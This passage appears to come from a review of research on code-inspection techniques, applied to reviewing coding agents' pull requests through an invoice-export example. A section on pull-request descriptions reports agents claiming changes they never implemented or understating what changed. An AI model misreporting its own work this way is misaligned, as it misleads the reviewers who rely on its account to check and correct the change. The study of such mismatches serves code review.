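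The same calculation shows that NASA's gain came mostly from individual readers finding more defects. In 1995 a developer using the usual technique found 24.6 per cent of the defects in a general document. Three independent readers at that rate would together find 57 per cent, but the simulated teams found only 48 per cent, presumably because everyone finds the easier defects. With perspective-based reading, the individual rate was 32.1 per cent. Three independent readers would then find 69 per cent, and the simulated teams found 62 per cent.

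The expected figure rises by 11.6 points just because each person found more. The teams gained 14.2 points, which leaves 2.6 points for reduced overlap. For the other three rows, the remainder is 0.8, 1.6 and 2.9 points. It is positive every time, but on this rough calculation, most of the large gain in 1995 seems to have come from better individual reading rather than from readers covering different ground.

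Regnell and colleagues tested directly whether readers in different roles find different defects, and found no significant difference between the roles. At Lund University in Sweden, they gave 30 fourth-year students the garage and cash machine documents, with ten students in each role. They also published a list of which student found which defect, so one can assemble every possible team of three students from the data.

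On the garage document, a team of three would have found 14.3 of the 30 defects on average, whether it had one reader in each role or all three in the same role. On the cash machine document, mixed teams would have found an average of 15.4 of the 29 defects, and same-role teams 15.0. The cash machine figures exclude one student, whose 13 finds are missing from the published list. The same gap seems to have affected the published statistical test for that document.

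Thirty students are too few to reveal a small difference. Regnell and colleagues ran simulations in which each role was good at finding one type of defect and worse at the others. Their test reliably detected this specialisation only when the gap in detection probability exceeded 20 or 30 percentage points, depending on how good the readers were. A gap that large would have meant strong specialisation among the students, who found only 25 per cent of the defects on average, although the researchers call it relatively small. The test could therefore have missed a modest benefit from mixing roles, but the team averages for the garage document suggest there was little or none.

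The most relevant question for a lone reviewer of a pull request is whether a procedure helps one person find more defects. The NASA experiment suggests that it does, but this is the result that practice is most likely to have distorted.

### Omissions in the Brazilian replications

*Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) compared perspective-based reading with a checklist at two Brazilian universities, with 18 undergraduates at each. The students read the garage and cash machine documents, for which the researchers now had longer lists of 32 and 37 defects.

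The results were inconclusive. Across both replications, students found an average of 11.7 per cent of the defects with the checklist and 13.8 per cent with perspective-based reading. Neither this difference nor the difference between simulated teams was significant. On the garage document, the nine checklist readers in the first replication found 20 different defects between them, and the nine perspective-based readers found 14. In the second replication these counts were reversed, which shows how much they can vary with only nine readers.

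Fabbri and colleagues also sorted the defects students found by type, so their data bear directly on whether the technique helps with omissions. The two documents contained 26 omissions, and 18 students read each document with each technique, so there were 468 chances to find an omission with each technique.

| Type of defect | Chances | Found with checklist | Found with perspective-based reading |
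|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 468 | 34 (7%) | 57 (12%) |
| All other defects | 774 | 109 (14%) | 113 (15%) |

Perspective-based readers' advantage came almost entirely from finding more omissions. They found more on both documents in both replications, although the garage document in the second replication accounts for almost half of the difference. This is the expected result if drafting a test or a manual makes people notice missing details.

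There are several reasons for caution. The students always used the checklist first, as the NASA developers had used their usual technique first. Practice is a less convincing explanation here, because it should have helped with the other defects too, but reading for a second time might conceivably help most with omissions. Fabbri and colleagues did not set out to test omissions specifically, and a difference could have turned up by chance in any of the six types of defect. They thought that both techniques seemed equally suitable for finding omissions and that the data were too limited for a firm conclusion.

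One reason for their view may be that they also counted how many different omissions each group of students found collectively. The checklist readers together found 15 of the 26 omissions, and so did the perspective-based readers. The technique appears to have made each student more likely to notice an omission that somebody would have noticed anyway. That is of little use to a large team but could help a single reviewer a good deal.

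Even then, a student using perspective-based reading missed about seven omissions out of eight. The students were undergraduates with little experience, and the NASA developers found far more of the defects in the same two documents. But omissions were harder for the students to find than other defects, whichever technique they used.

### Who ran the experiments

Regnell and colleagues summarise eight experiments that compared a scenario-based technique with ad hoc or checklist-based reading. The results varied with who took part.

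| Experiment | Technique | Compared with | Readers | Technique better? | Shares an author with the first experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | Defect-based | Ad hoc, checklist | 48 students | Yes | First experiment |
| Lucent, 1998 | Defect-based | Ad hoc, checklist | 18 professionals | Yes | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | Defect-based | Ad hoc, checklist | 30 students | No | No |
| Linköping, 1998 | Defect-based | Checklist | 24 students | No | No |
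| Strathclyde, 1998 | Defect-based | Checklist | 50 students | On one document of two | No |
| NASA, 1996 | Perspective-based | Usual technique | 26 professionals | In part | First experiment |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | 51 students | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | 66 students | Yes | Yes |

Three of the six replications share an author with the first experiment on the same technique, and the results of all three favoured it. The other three used the same two specifications as Porter, Votta and Basili, but their results did not clearly favour the technique.

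Bias is one explanation, even if no one was dishonest. People who designed a technique may teach it with more conviction, pick documents that suit it, or mark vague defect reports more leniently when the reader used it. Basili and colleagues guarded against lenient marking by having two people mark each review without knowing which technique the reader had used.

Regnell and colleagues describe Hayes's 1999 statistical synthesis of the five experiments on defect-based reading. The effects varied too much between experiments to be estimates of one common effect. Hayes offered two other possible reasons for the variation, that the American readers knew the formal notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. Nobody could test either with the available data. The second fits poorly with the Strathclyde results, where the scenario readers beat the checklist readers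 on the cruise control document but not on the other one. The first is more worrying for reviewers of agents' code, who often have to read code in a style they did not choose.

The original teams may also have known things about running the experiment that they never wrote down. Fabbri and colleagues had trouble assembling a consistent set of materials from Maryland because several versions had accumulated. They had to ask the original experimenters for clarification, and they ran a pilot study because none of those experimenters would be present. Their replications are an exception to the pattern, since Basili and Shull from the NASA experiment were co-authors and the results were still inconclusive. But if a technique works well only when its designers are there to teach it, most software teams will get little from it.

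Regnell and colleagues also summarize results from the 1998 Maryland experiment and one in Trondheim. In Maryland, readers with low or medium experience did better with perspective-based reading than with ad hoc reading, by a lenient standard of significance, but highly experienced readers did not. Readers at every experience level found fewer defects per hour with the technique, whereas the Brazilian students found more per hour than they had with the checklist. The Trondheim experiment, with 48 students, compared the original technique with a version with more detailed instructions. The students who used the detailed version took longer and did not have a significantly higher detection rate.

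### Ciolkowski's aggregation

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on how perspective-based reading affects what a team finds, and found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, perspective-based teams were more effective than ad hoc teams but less effective than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong indicators of researcher bias, where a study's result depends partly on who carried it out.

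Ciolkowski was one of the experimenters at Kaiserslautern, where perspective-based reading had performed better. Ciolkowski's conclusion goes against that earlier result, which makes it fairly credible.

The ranking is odd, though, because Porter and Votta found checklists no better than ad hoc reading, and significantly worse among their professionals. If that were generally true, a technique that beats ad hoc reading should easily beat checklists. The results probably differ because the two comparisons come from different experiments, with different readers and checklists. A checklist can be a few vague reminders or a careful set of questions, and a poor one makes whatever it is compared with look better. The aggregation therefore does not establish that any given checklist would beat a well-made set of scenarios.

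The exact effect sizes may also be inaccurate. Madeyski and Kitchenham later corrected and reanalysed Ciolkowski's data, according to the documentation of the data set *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*. Such mistakes are common in the field. In *Meta-analysis for families of experiments in software engineering*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019) tried to reproduce 13 published analyses that each combined several related experiments, and succeeded with five. A frequent problem was that the same people had used both techniques, but researchers analysed the results as if separate groups had used them.

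None of these results support the strong claims of the 1990s. A reader with some procedure probably finds more defects than a reader with none, but scenarios have not been proven better than a decent checklist, even on the documents they were designed for. A checklist also takes less work to produce and needs less training, so it is the right baseline for any scenario that a team writes for agents' pull requests. The best reason to expect a scenario to outperform a checklist is the 23 extra omissions that the Brazilian students found.

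## Results on code and on small changes

In the late 1990s, researchers began writing perspective-based scenarios for design diagrams and code. More recent experiments have tested checklists and step-by-step guidance on code changes, which are even closer to a pull request.

### Design diagrams

Two experiments found opposite results when comparing perspective-based reading with a checklist for inspecting designs drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams.

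*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment with 18 practitioners who were taking a course in object-oriented development. They had a median of two years' programming experience, and none had taken part in an inspection before. They inspected the designs of a web-based quiz and a shop's sales system, which the experimenters had seeded with 21 and 19 defects respectively. Each person read one design with the checklist and the other as a designer, tester or implementer. One group started with the checklist and the other with a role, so practice could not favour one technique as it may have at NASA.

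Teams of three found 58 per cent of the defects with perspective-based reading and 43 per cent with the checklist. They also spent less time per defect with perspective-based reading, 56 minutes against 132. Almost half of that saving came from shorter team meetings, which a lone reviewer doesn't have. Excluding meetings, the figures were 43 and 85 minutes.

These averages come from only six teams. The experimenters also had to write the checklist themselves, because they could find none for object-oriented designs. A weak checklist would have made their scenarios look better by comparison. Nothing in the results suggests that it was weak, but the signs of researcher bias that Ciolkowski found make this a reasonable worry.

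*An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* reports an experiment that Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues ran at Osaka University in December 2001. Each of 59 third-year students used one technique to inspect one design, which contained 15 planted defects. On average, students found 70 per cent of the defects with the checklist and 69 per cent with perspective-based reading.

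The checklist readers probably found more defects, although the results look like a tie. They inspected every diagram, while the perspective-based readers saw only the diagrams that suited their role, and the 69 per cent seems to be a share of the defects in those diagrams. Perspective-based readers spent 51 minutes on average, at 10.2 minutes per defect, so each must have found about five defects. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes, at 6.2 minutes per defect, and found about ten.

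Sabaliauskaite and colleagues then pooled the students' findings into simulated teams of three. Groups of checklist teams did better in at least 98 per cent of the comparisons for each design. Part of the reason must be that all three members of a checklist team read every diagram, whereas some diagrams had only one reader in a perspective-based team. The experiment therefore tested the effect of dividing up the material as much as that of taking a role. A team that gives its reviewers roles should probably still have each of them read the whole change.

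### Code at Bosch Telecom

The best evidence for perspective-based reading on code comes from the Bosch scenarios, which Laitenberger and colleagues tested in 1998 in three runs with 20 professional developers each. The developers inspected C modules from Bosch's own products, each with 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects. Each module's author or another experienced developer had planted defects of the kind that testing usually reveals and a compiler does not.

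Every developer read one module with a checklist of 27 questions and another as either a code analyst or a tester. Again, half the groups used the checklist first. The experimenters then paired each code analyst with a tester and counted the defects either had found.

Pairs found between 58 and 78 per cent of the defects on average, and they found more with perspective-based reading in all three runs. The published effect sizes imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. The 9-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the three gains together are hard to explain by chance.

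Laitenberger and colleagues report a combined probability of 0.000016 for such results if the technique made no difference. This appears to be a mistake, because their method requires six degrees of freedom and the published figure matches a calculation with two. With six, the probability is about 0.001, which is still strong evidence. The same correction raises the probability for the time readers spent per defect from 0.001 to about 0.035, so the saving in reading time is less certain than the gain in defects found.

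The experimenters also had to group developers around Bosch's schedules, so they could not assign them at random. All the code came from one company. Nobody read a module in their usual way for comparison, so the studies did not measure how much either technique improves on ordinary review. The Bosch studies are still more convincing than most of the experiments on requirements, because the participants were professionals reading familiar kinds of code and the order of the techniques varied.

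### What the Bosch readers compared the code with

Each developer at Bosch received a specification of what the code should do, and the experimenters treated it as free of defects. These are the code analyst's steps:

1. List the functions in the module and draw a call graph, which shows which functions use which others.
2. Start with the functions that use no others. Mark the assignments in each one, where the code stores a value, and work out what they do.
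3. Combine these into larger pieces, taking account of conditions and loops, until it is clear what the whole function does. Write that down.
4. Compare this description with the comments in the code and with the specification, and report any difference that turns out to be a defect.

The steps come with five questions, one of which is whether the specification describes any operations that the code does not implement. This addresses omissions about as directly as possible, but it can only catch missing operations that the specification describes. A reviewer of the invoice export would find one operation in the prompt, see that the code performs it, and answer no, regardless of what else was missing.

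The scenario also assumes that the reader has a whole module. A diff may show three lines of one function and ten of another, so a reviewer would have to open the surrounding files to draw a call graph. Opening them could be useful, since some omissions are visible only there, but it takes time.

With perspective-based reading, the Bosch developers averaged between 133 and 151 minutes per module, or roughly 200 to 360 lines an hour. At that pace, a 160-line change would take between 27 and 48 minutes, several times as long as the ten minutes in GitHub's schedule. Checklist readers were not much faster, and in one of the three runs they were slower.

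The developers also found perspective-based reading harder to use. When Laitenberger and colleagues asked which reading method was easiest, 34 of the 60 chose the checklist, 13 their everyday practice and 11 perspective-based reading. The experimenters could check that developers had followed a scenario because the developers handed in their call graphs and test cases. Nobody collects these in an ordinary project, and a busy reviewer might soon stop making them.

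### Pairs and lone readers

Laitenberger and colleagues report how many defects pairs of readers found, but not how many each reader found. This is a serious gap for anyone who reviews pull requests alone, because a technique can increase the number of defects a pair finds even if each reader finds fewer.

A model in their appendix makes it easy to see how. Suppose that a checklist reader has a 0.5 chance of finding any given defect. A code analyst has a 0.8 chance of finding the half of the defects that the role is meant to catch, but only a 0.12 chance of finding the others. For the tester it is the other way round. A pair misses a defect only if both readers miss it, so the expected detection rates are:

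- two checklist readers: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent
- a code analyst and a tester: 1 − 0.2 × 0.88 = 82 per cent
- one checklist reader: 50 per cent
- one code analyst or tester: (0.8 + 0.12) / 2 = 46 per cent

Specialising raises the share of defects a pair finds by 7 percentage points but lowers a lone reader's share by 4. If the code analyst's chance of finding the other defects were 0.46 instead of 0.12, the pair would find 89 per cent of defects and a lone reader 63 per cent, so both would benefit from specialising.

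Laitenberger and colleagues made up these probabilities for a different purpose, which was to challenge the common assumption that perspective-based reading works by reducing the overlap between readers. When the lower chance is 0.46, both members of a perspective-based pair find the same defect 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for two checklist readers, yet the perspective-based pair still finds more defects overall. The benefit depends on how much better a role makes people at finding the defects it covers and how much worse it makes them at finding the rest.

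The NASA results fit the more favourable version, since most of that gain seemed to come from individual reviewers finding more defects. The published Bosch results don't show which version applied there. Until somebody measures this on code, a lone reviewer who takes only the tester's role runs a risk that a pair would not.

### Other experiments on code

The Bosch result is not typical. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise two less favourable results from 2002. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood compared reading techniques on object-oriented code and found the checklist most effective. Wohlin and colleagues combined 21 data sets from requirements inspections and 10 from code inspections, and found that checklists again did better than ad hoc or perspective-based reading.

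*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the later literature as divided. For example, Abdelnabi and colleagues found in 2004 that a technique that prescribes the order of reading beat a checklist, but McMeekin and colleagues did not find this benefit in 2009.

The Bosch studies deserve more weight than any one of these, because they repeated the comparison three times with professionals. But the contrary results come from several research groups, and all favor the checklist. A team that already has a good checklist for code can't count on gaining 12 points by replacing it with scenarios.

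### Guidance on small and large changes

All these readers inspected complete modules or documents. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested guidance for reviewing code changes, which they showed as diffs in a web-based review tool. They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Most of them did not regularly review code.

The developers reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, and looked only for defects in how the program works. One group had no guidance. Another had a checklist of 18 questions, and each known defect had at least one relevant question. The third group had the same questions in a "guided checklist". Their tool began with some general questions, then led them through the change one class and one method at a time. It highlighted the relevant code and did not let them continue until they had ticked off each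 item.

| Change | Lines shown | Known defects | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

On the small change, the guided group found almost three times as large a share of the defects as the unguided group. This was an average of 0.6 defects per person instead of 0.2, and the guided group had only 15 members. The guided group also took much longer, 25 minutes compared with 14.

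The advantage was statistically significant in a simple analysis but disappeared once Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues adjusted for stress, hours already worked that day and time spent on the review. Adjusting for review time may be too strict, because a procedure could well work by making people slow down, in which case the extra time is part of its effect.

On Large A, the guided group did worst, although they spent nearly twice as long as the people without guidance. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that a tool that dictates every step overwhelms people on a long review, and that they need some freedom in how they use the questions. The ordinary checklist left them that freedom, and it was the best of the three on Large B, where it also helped people find defects faster.

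More strikingly, developers found few defects with or without guidance. On Large B, which had ten defects, those without guidance found about one defect for every eight people. Many of the developers apparently did not understand what they were reading. They answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes correctly. Few had ever used jEdit, and 39 of the 67 had already worked more than eight hours that day. With detection rates this low, it would have been hard to measure a benefit even from a useful procedure.

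A project's maintainer would surely do better at reviewing a change to it. But agents can also change parts of a codebase that the reviewer barely knows, and a list of questions does not replace understanding the code.

Like a scenario, the guided checklist prescribes steps, but the reader doesn't build anything. It also directs the reader mostly to code that exists. On the invoice export, the reader would check the new endpoint and the method behind the button, but wouldn't be prompted to look for a permission check that the agent never wrote unless the checklist included a question about permissions.

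### Telling reviewers what to look for

An intervention that took much less effort worked better. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of whom reviewed code every day, to review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two security vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

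Some reviewers received no special instructions. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same information and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had only the seven relevant to the change. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities.

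| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives 61 per cent for the last figure, but it also says that 28 of the 41 reviewers found MD5, which is 68 per cent.)

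Braz and colleagues write that reviewers given any of the security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of vulnerabilities found rose from 12 to 54 per cent, a factor of about four and a half. This is still a much larger effect than any reading technique has produced.

The checklists added little or nothing. With about 40 reviewers in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of 20 percentage points from the tailored list. But that list had an advantage it couldn't have in a real review, because someone who knew what was wrong with the code had cut it down to the relevant questions.

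The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Nine of the reviewers who didn't receive it said they had missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something other than security. The only one in that group who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. Most of the others probably knew that passwords don't belong in a log but weren't thinking about it.

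This result bears on perspective-based reading, because giving reviewers a role partly means telling them what to think about. If that is what helps, a sentence such as "read this as the customer who will download the file" might provide much of the benefit without several pages of steps. Lanubile and Calefato's comparison of scenarios with equally focused checklists suggests the same.

"Look for what is missing" may not work as well as "look for security problems". The security reviewers could judge the code by widely known rules. An unencrypted password in a log is wrong in nearly any program, so they needed no specification to recognise it. No such rule settles whether an invoice export should include drafts, so a reviewer would need a specification to tell whether leaving them out is a mistake. Even the security instruction helped less when reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge. Most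 of those who still missed the MD5 problem and explained why said they didn't know enough.

An instruction like this could also distract reviewers from other problems. Braz and colleagues counted only the two vulnerabilities, so their results do not show whether the security reviewers missed more ordinary mistakes.

### Omissions and agents

None of these experiments appears to have a published detection rate for omissions alone. Both vulnerabilities that Braz and colleagues planted were commissions, one a statement that logged too much and the other a call to the wrong algorithm. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues counted all functional defects together, and so did Laitenberger and colleagues at Bosch.

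The design experiments come slightly closer to testing how well reviewers find omissions. Laitenberger and colleagues included completeness defects, where a diagram lacks something it needs, but their main results combine these with other defects. At Osaka, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues put omissions in the same category as superfluous information. When they repeated the team comparison without that category, the checklist teams still did better, so omissions alone cannot explain the checklist's lead. The comparison does not show which technique was better at finding omissions.

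The only detection rates that compare perspective-based reading with a checklist for omissions therefore come from the Brazilian students, who read requirements. No one has tested whether drafting a test or a manual helps a person notice what is missing from code.

No experiment appears to have tried perspective-based or defect-based reading on agent-written pull requests. There is even less evidence for defect-based reading, because the experiments on design and code all used perspective-based reading. In the Bosch report, Laitenberger and colleagues mention that researchers had adapted perspective-based reading, but not defect-based reading, to code.

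Results from code inspection do not automatically apply to modern code review, even when a person wrote the change. Braz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that inspection theories "do not transfer seamlessly", because modern review is lighter and has lost much of the structure that made inspections reliable. The Bosch studies are the strongest reason to expect some benefit on agents' code, but the readers in them worked in pairs, spent more than two hours on a module and had a specification they could trust.

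## What to review against when the task was a short prompt

The invoice export doesn't produce PDF files, but no reviewer would call that an omission, because nobody wanted PDFs. Likewise, if the export doesn't write to the company's audit log, which records who took which data out of the system, that is an omission only if somebody required the log entry.

In a 2026 survey, 63 per cent of developers said they compare an agent's output with the requirements. When the task was a short prompt, someone has to work out those requirements first.

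*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit requirements, which are in the task description, from implicit ones, which follow from the description together with the project's documented behaviour. A reviewer can check the explicit requirements using only the prompt but needs other sources for the implicit ones, and those sources differ a good deal in what they can show.

### How much people tell their agents

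Developers normally give coding agents sparse requests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) sorted 718 opening requests from a smaller snapshot of this collection by the information they contained. Sixty-four per cent gave only the bug to fix or the feature to add. The share rises to 88 per cent with requests that also included some stray detail, such as a link or a date. Only 5 per cent of the bug reports described the behaviour the developer wanted instead, and 9 per cent of the feature requests gave a reason for the feature.

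These requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 39 for the invoice prompt, though pasted error messages may account for much of that average. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a single project in which over 80 per cent of 2,801 prompts had 100 words or fewer, and the background information was in files that the agent could read.

Kim and colleagues also tested which missing information matters by giving four models the same bug-fixing tasks with different parts of the description removed. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the environment made no consistent difference, but removing the desired behaviour lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. A reviewer would also compare the fix with the desired behaviour, so leaving it out makes the review harder too.

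Agents rarely ask for information missing from the prompt. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Anthropic's agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. The users were early adopters of a logging tool, so other developers may behave differently.

Running an agent several times and comparing the results can miss a gap in the prompt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this method on short Python exercises with information missing. Depending on the model and the exercises, all ten attempts behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks. On those tasks, the attempts all followed the same reading of the prompt, so comparing them would not have revealed the gap.

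### The prompt and the linked issue

The prompt is the best evidence of what its author wanted on the points it covers. With the invoice prompt, a reviewer can catch an export in the wrong format, or a change that does something nobody requested. In a longer session, developers keep correcting the agent, so a reviewer who reads only the first message will miss the requirements in later ones.

A reviewer who didn't write the prompt may not have access to it. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) covers only Copilot's pull requests, because the prompts for the other four agents in its dataset are not available on GitHub. Without the prompt, a reviewer of those agents' work would have to guess the task from the agent's description of it.

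A linked issue often contains more than the prompt. Kim and colleagues found the desired behaviour in 74 per cent of the bug reports in two widely used benchmarks, which draw mostly on GitHub issues. One benchmark excluded vague issues and the other added written requirements, so ordinary issues probably contain less. Still, an issue can include the discussion behind a feature, with the options the team rejected, which a reviewer is unlikely to find elsewhere.

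The discussion can also mislead reviewers, since it may include proposals that nobody agreed to. It may also include requirements that the agent never received, because Copilot does not receive comments that people add after assigning the issue. A reviewer should still record those features as missing from the product, even if the agent did not cause the omission.

Most agent-written pull requests don't seem to have a linked issue. The *AIDev* (2026) dataset records 4,923 links to issues, and its curated part contains 33,596 pull requests from popular projects. Even if every link belonged to a different pull request, only 15 per cent would have one. The count may miss informal mentions, but reviewers can't rely on an issue for the typical agent-written change.

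### A plan the agent wrote

Some agents can write a plan before they edit anything. Such plans are common. When Kim and colleagues filtered their data, they excluded about a third of the 1,589 opening requests because these were plans that Claude Code had written.

A plan shows how the agent understood the task, and checking the diff against it will expose any step the agent planned but skipped. But the agent wrote the plan from the same short prompt. For the invoice export, the plan might be to add an endpoint, add a button and write a test. The agent did all three, so the plan would make the change look complete.

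The plan becomes a much better reference if somebody who knows the product corrects it before the work starts. Some developers do this. In Baumann and colleagues' data, leaving plan mode made up only 0.1 per cent of agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7 per cent of users' interruptions. A plan approved without much thought is more dangerous than no plan, because a later reviewer may take the approval as proof that a colleague considered what the plan should contain.

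### Conventions and instruction files

Reviewers can check a change against the project's conventions, which exist before the task does. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 160 conventions in six Python projects and determined which applied to each of 121 tasks. In about two thirds of the cases where a convention applied, the task description did not mention it.

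Three small models, working without extra guidance, followed between 43 and 52 per cent of these unmentioned conventions on average. Across all conventions, they followed 88 to 96 per cent of those about how the software behaves, but only 25 to 34 per cent of those about duties such as writing tests, documentation and changelog entries. Stronger models may do better, but the pattern suggests that reviewers should check these duties in particular.

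In one task, an agent extended a function in Jinja, a tool that generates text such as web pages from templates. The change passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires with every code change. A reviewer with the guide open would notice the omission almost immediately.

Other conventions exist only in the code. Tiktoken, which splits text into units for language models, repairs certain malformed characters before it processes them, and a comment explains why. An agent added a second way to process text without the repair, and its change passed all 18 checks. A reviewer would have to read the old code beside the new to notice the omission. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar omissions in a migration, where the agent carried over the rules that the old code enforced explicitly but missed filters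 hidden in its database queries.

Unwritten conventions are harder to be sure of. Several Jinja functions return the same kind of placeholder when they receive an empty list, but this is not a general rule, because `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. He et al. built a tool that looks for such exceptions before it accepts a convention, but 14 per cent of the accepted conventions in a sample were still wrong.

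Many projects now also write rules for agents in instruction files such as AGENTS.md. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median length of these instructions is 818 words per project, and 98 per cent of projects that have them include at least one rule. The most common subjects are code conventions, building the software and the agent's conduct, followed by documentation and testing. A reviewer could find a rule there about updating the help pages, but is unlikely to find one about whether customers want drafts in a spreadsheet.

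The rules may also be wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and found that 71.9 per cent received no substantive review of those changes. One file directed agents to use a version of Go that did not exist when the rule was written. If an agent follows a bad rule, its work will look correct to a reviewer who relies on the same file.

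### Existing tests

Existing tests show what the software must keep doing. If the new invoice export breaks the invoices page, a test of that page may fail. Tests of similar features also help. If a test checks that an older export writes to the audit log, the team very likely wants the new export to do the same. But all these tests predate the invoice export, so they can pass no matter what it leaves out.

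Even tests that people write for a specific task miss a lot. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 changes that recent models had written and that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each change, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the change seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed, and a second agent then checked the test against the task description. By this standard, 34.4 per cent of the changes violated a requirement, with rates from 7.6 to 53.6 per cent across the benchmarks. The invoicing company can't copy this method in full, because it has no reference solution.

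*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap when coding agents were asked to build other AI agents. The coding agents received written requirements and two example cases. The researchers then scored the agents they built on six more cases, which covered some stated requirements missing from the examples. Agents that were built from scratch and scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the other cases. A CSV export is far easier to build, but the invoice agent's only test has one user with two invoices. A reviewer who treats that test as a definition of the task will make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

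### The pull request description

The agent's pull request description is the most convenient reference because it covers this particular change and sits next to the diff, but it is a poor one for finding omissions. If the agent missed a requirement, such as writing to the audit log, it will leave that out of both the code and the description, so comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

Comparing them can still reveal a different failure, where the agent did not do what it claims. (Work reports can contain false claims too.) Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a score from 0 to 1 with three parts:

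- **Scope, 30 per cent:** whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- **File types, 40 per cent:** whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, actually changed.
- **Task type, 30 per cent:** whether its wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix.

A score below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch, and 406 pull requests, or 1.7 per cent, had one. The weights make the score depend heavily on file types. A description that fails completely on file types can score at most 0.6, which is always a high mismatch, but one that fails completely on scope or task type alone can still score 0.7 and pass. If the invoice agent wrote that the export respects the user's filters when it does not, the score would probably not change.

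Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests that two people had labelled by hand. It caught about 55 per cent of the descriptions that the annotators considered misaligned (recall 0.548), and about 74 per cent of those it flagged were real mismatches (precision 0.742). Correcting the 406 flagged pull requests for both kinds of error gives roughly 550 (406 × 0.742 / 0.548), or 2.4 per cent. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. Descriptions that were partly wrong also counted as aligned.

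The annotators classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type of mismatch. The most common type, at 45.4 per cent, was claiming changes that the agent had not implemented. Another 22 per cent of the descriptions understated what had changed, and 19 per cent were placeholders or otherwise incomplete.

Many of the false claims may be easy to spot. False claims made up 74 per cent of Copilot's mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4 per cent of the Copilot pull requests with high mismatch scores. Copilot opens a draft before it does the work, so some of these descriptions may be plans it never carried out. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, which fits this explanation. The data come from 2025 agents, and newer ones may produce fewer or different mismatches.

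The low rate of mismatches should not reassure a reviewer who is looking for omissions, because a description can match its code even when both leave out the same requirement.

### Eight requirements for the invoice export

Suppose the company's invoices page shows 100 invoices at a time and lets users filter them by date and status. The application already exports customers and payments, and both exports write to the audit log. The contribution guide requires anyone who adds a feature to update the help pages. With this information, a reviewer can expand the seven-word prompt into eight requirements, the first two of which are explicit in the prompt.

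| Requirement | What supports it | Where reviewers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The file is in CSV format | The prompt | Whether to separate fields with commas or with semicolons, which spreadsheets in some countries expect |
| 2. It contains only the user's own invoices | "Their invoices" in the prompt, and the access rules of the invoices page | Whether "their" means the person's or the whole business's |
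| 3. It includes invoices beyond the first 100 | The prompt, read with the code that loads the page | Whether very large exports need a limit |
| 4. It respects the filters the user has set | The invoices page, and perhaps the older exports | Whether the user wants the filtered list or everything |
| 5. A comma inside a field does not split it in two | The usual rules of the CSV format | Hardly anywhere |
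| 6. It works when there are no invoices | The older exports and their tests | Whether to produce a file with only headings, show a message or disable the button |
| 7. It writes an entry to the audit log | The code of both older exports | Whether two examples make a rule |
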